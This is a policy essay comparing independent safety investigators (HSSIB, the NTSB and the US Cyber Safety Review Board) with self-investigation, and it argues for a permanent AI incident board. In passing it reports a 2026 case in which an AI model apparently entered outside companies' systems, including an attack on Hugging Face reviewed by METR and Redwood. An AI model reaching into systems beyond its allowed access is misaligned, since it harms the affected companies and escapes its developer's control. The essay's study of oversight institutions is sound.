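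Both inquiries also came very late. At Shrewsbury, some families waited about 20 years for an independent explanation. Carl Macrae and Charles Vincent, who study safety in healthcare, argued in 2014 that the health service needed a permanent investigator like those in transport. It would be independent of hospitals and regulators, look for causes across the whole system, and build expertise that a one-off inquiry loses when it closes.

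### A national investigator and its safe space

The government set up the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch in 2017, modelling it on accident boards but placing it inside a body of the health service. At first, the branch had no legal power to compel evidence.

In 2018 the branch began taking over some maternity investigations from hospitals. It investigated when a mother died, or when a full-term baby died during labour or in the first week of life, or suffered a severe brain injury. The outcome now determined whether there was an outside investigation, so a hospital could no longer label such a death as minor and review it privately, as the Shrewsbury trust had done. For AI, the equivalent would be a rule requiring an outside investigation whenever a model enters an outside company's systems, even if the developer considers it a harmless mistake.

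The branch's national investigations relied on a "safe space", in which investigators keep what witnesses tell them confidential so that staff can speak freely. *Healthcare safety investigations must offer a safe space for learning* (Macrae, 2018) defended the idea while Parliament was considering how to put it into law. An early draft of the law would also have let approved hospitals run safe-space investigations of themselves, but the government dropped that part after a parliamentary committee objected.

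The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) replaced the branch in 2023. The Department of Health and Social Care's fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026) explains that HSSIB's investigators can enter premises and demand documents, and that the law generally forbids them to disclose protected material. HSSIB therefore has the powers that Arnold and Llerena want for an AI investigator, and a promise of confidentiality meant to stop those powers from silencing witnesses.

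That promise may harm families. The charity Action against Medical Accidents warned that it could keep patients from learning the truth about their own care. English hospitals have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to be open with patients when something goes wrong. *The conflict between the safe space and duty of candour* (Beaumont, 2026) argues that this duty conflicts with the safe space. Beaumont works for a firm that carries out clinical investigations.

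A law can reduce the conflict by protecting what witnesses say but not the underlying facts. Investigators could then tell a mother that nobody had checked her baby's heartbeat for an hour, while keeping the midwife's account of why confidential. Similarly, Hugging Face could receive a full timeline of an attack on its systems without reading an OpenAI engineer's interview.

A promise of confidentiality also works only if staff believe it. In a 2026 parliamentary debate, Labour MP Janet Daby praised HSSIB's work on cases where vulnerable staff were afraid to come forward. This is some evidence that the safe space helps, but nobody knows what the same people would have told their own hospital.

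### The attempt to merge HSSIB with the regulator

In July 2025 Penny Dash, whom the government had asked to review patient safety, recommended moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. She thought that England had too many overlapping safety organisations and that investigations led to many recommendations but few tangible improvements. An earlier review by Dash had shown how the CQC itself "had been letting people down", according to the government's statement in UK Parliament's *Report on patient safety across the Health and Care landscape in England* (2025).

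The government accepted the recommendation and included the merger in a bill in May 2026. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026) is a transcript of a committee debate in July, in which Karin Smyth, the health minister, said that HSSIB's isolation had weakened its influence. The new unit would stay separate inside the CQC and keep the safe space.

Caroline Johnson, speaking for the opposition, replied that HSSIB had issued only 56 recommendations, compared with about 1,400 from 30 public inquiries, so it could hardly be the main source of clutter. She also asked what would happen if the CQC's poor inspections had contributed to an incident. HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, had told the committee that a unit inside the CQC would find it "very difficult" to comment on how the CQC was doing its job. Congress had tried to remove the same conflict from the NTSB in 1974.

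The CQC didn't want this arrangement either. In evidence quoted by Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*, it pointed out that its investigators would hold information its inspectors couldn't see or act on. For example, an investigator might learn in confidence that a ward was dangerous while an inspector rated it safe. The two halves of the CQC might even face each other in court.

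Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reports that the government dropped the merger in October 2026. HSSIB had expected to be abolished for more than a year. It survived partly because Parliament had created it by law, so ministers could not abolish it without Parliament's approval, and this gave opponents time to organise.

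The maternity investigations had already moved in 2023, though, when HSSIB replaced the old branch. The programme, which had taken cases away from hospitals, became part of the CQC, which regulates hospitals.

Dash's complaint about recommendations deserves more attention than the merger did. HSSIB can require hospitals to talk to its investigators, but it can't make them change anything. The NTSB can't force changes either, but by 2007 it had issued more than 12,000 recommendations, and about 83% had led to acceptable improvements. That is a good record for advice, although some improvements took years. One reason is Congress's interest in the recommendations. In 2006 it made the FAA explain in writing why it hadn't carried out the ones the board most wanted. An AI board could publish a list of its most wanted recommendations for each developer.

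### The cyber board and Microsoft's correction

In the summer of 2023, hackers backed by the Chinese state used a stolen signing key to read email that Microsoft hosted. They accessed the accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, as Fortune (2024) reported. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

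On 6 September Microsoft published its investigators' explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. It said the key had ended up in a crash dump, a snapshot of a computer's memory saved when a program fails, and that the hackers had probably stolen it from there. Microsoft admitted it had no logs of the theft, but still presented the explanation as the result of a completed investigation.

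The Cyber Safety Review Board, which was reviewing the same intrusion, found that Microsoft had no evidence the key had ever been in a crash dump, according to TechTarget. Microsoft admitted to the board in November that its post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024) quotes the board's conclusion that Microsoft still didn't know the root cause.

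This is probably the clearest case of a permanent investigator improving a company's public account. Microsoft had admitted to the board in private that its account was wrong, so better access alone would not have helped the public. Customers found out because the board kept asking about a correction and could publish its own report, which blamed the intrusion on a "cascade" of avoidable errors. METR similarly helped readers by comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report.

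The board managed this without subpoena power because Microsoft cooperated. A company that sells email to the government has a strong reason to cooperate with an official inquiry. An AI developer without large government contracts would have less to lose by refusing, so the Microsoft case is weak evidence that an AI board could do without legal powers.

The board combined officials from agencies such as the FBI and the NSA with people PC Gamer called "industry leaders". Its members could compare Microsoft with other cloud companies, and they found that those companies had security controls Microsoft lacked. But the board's usual deputy chair was a security executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft for cloud customers, so another member took that role for the Microsoft review. This was a sensible precaution, though in a small industry the replacement is likely to know both companies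 too.

The board also did not always investigate what it was supposed to. President Biden's order creating it told it to begin with SolarWinds, a Russian operation discovered in 2020 that had reached several US government agencies. The board investigated a software flaw instead and never published a report on SolarWinds. The agencies had failed to notice the attack for months, so the many government officials on the board had reason to find the subject uncomfortable. An AI board that could choose its cases would need to explain publicly why it had declined one.

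In January 2025, soon after President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the board and of its other advisory committees. The board's members were then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies. The board was based on an executive order and its members had no protected terms, so the new administration could dismiss them all without asking Congress. The bill that members of Congress proposed in November 2026 would give a successor a firmer legal basis.

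Even a law may not be enough to keep investigators independent. In May 2025 the Trump administration removed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chairman, before his term ended. The NTSB continued its investigations, which the cyber board could not do, but members who can be dismissed at any time may hesitate to blame a government agency.

### Speed

Permanent investigators have often been slow, while METR's review of OpenAI was very fast.

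| Investigation | Incident | Report | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face attack | July 2026 | August 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Cyber board, Microsoft intrusion | Discovered June 2023 | April 2024 | 10 months |
| NTSB, Flight 587 | November 2001 | October 2004 | 3 years |
| NTSB, TWA Flight 800 | July 1996 | August 2000 | 4 years |

The comparison is somewhat unfair because METR's scope was narrow, while the NTSB had to recover the wreckage of TWA 800 from the sea. But even two years would be a long time in AI. A developer may replace the model several times before the report appears, and the newer models could repeat the behaviour in the meantime.

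The NTSB partly solves this by releasing verified facts and urgent recommendations before it has settled on a cause, though an early recommendation may turn out to concern something unrelated to the crash. The National Academies also warn that the parties sometimes try to shape public opinion in their favour during the long wait for a finding. To prevent this, the NTSB bans the parties from commenting publicly, so a board that relaxed the ban for AI developers would have to publish its own facts quickly.

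### No controlled comparison

No controlled study has compared any of these bodies with self-investigation. Flying has become much safer since 1967, but aircraft, training and regulation have also improved, so the NTSB isn't responsible for all of the gain. The 83% figure shows that others usually acted on its recommendations, but it doesn't show that its explanations were right. The Morecambe Bay and Shrewsbury inquiries did re-examine cases that hospitals had already reviewed, but only at places where something had gone badly wrong.

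England's national branch took over maternity investigations gradually, so for a time some hospitals were still reviewing cases that the branch would have investigated elsewhere. Researchers passed up a good opportunity to compare the two. They could have given both sets of reports to experts who didn't know who had written them, and asked which set had missed more.

A new AI board could set up a better test from the start. It would be too small to investigate every incident, so after taking the most serious ones, it could choose some of the rest at random and leave the others to the developers. Outside experts could then examine the evidence from both groups and count the important facts and causes that each report missed.
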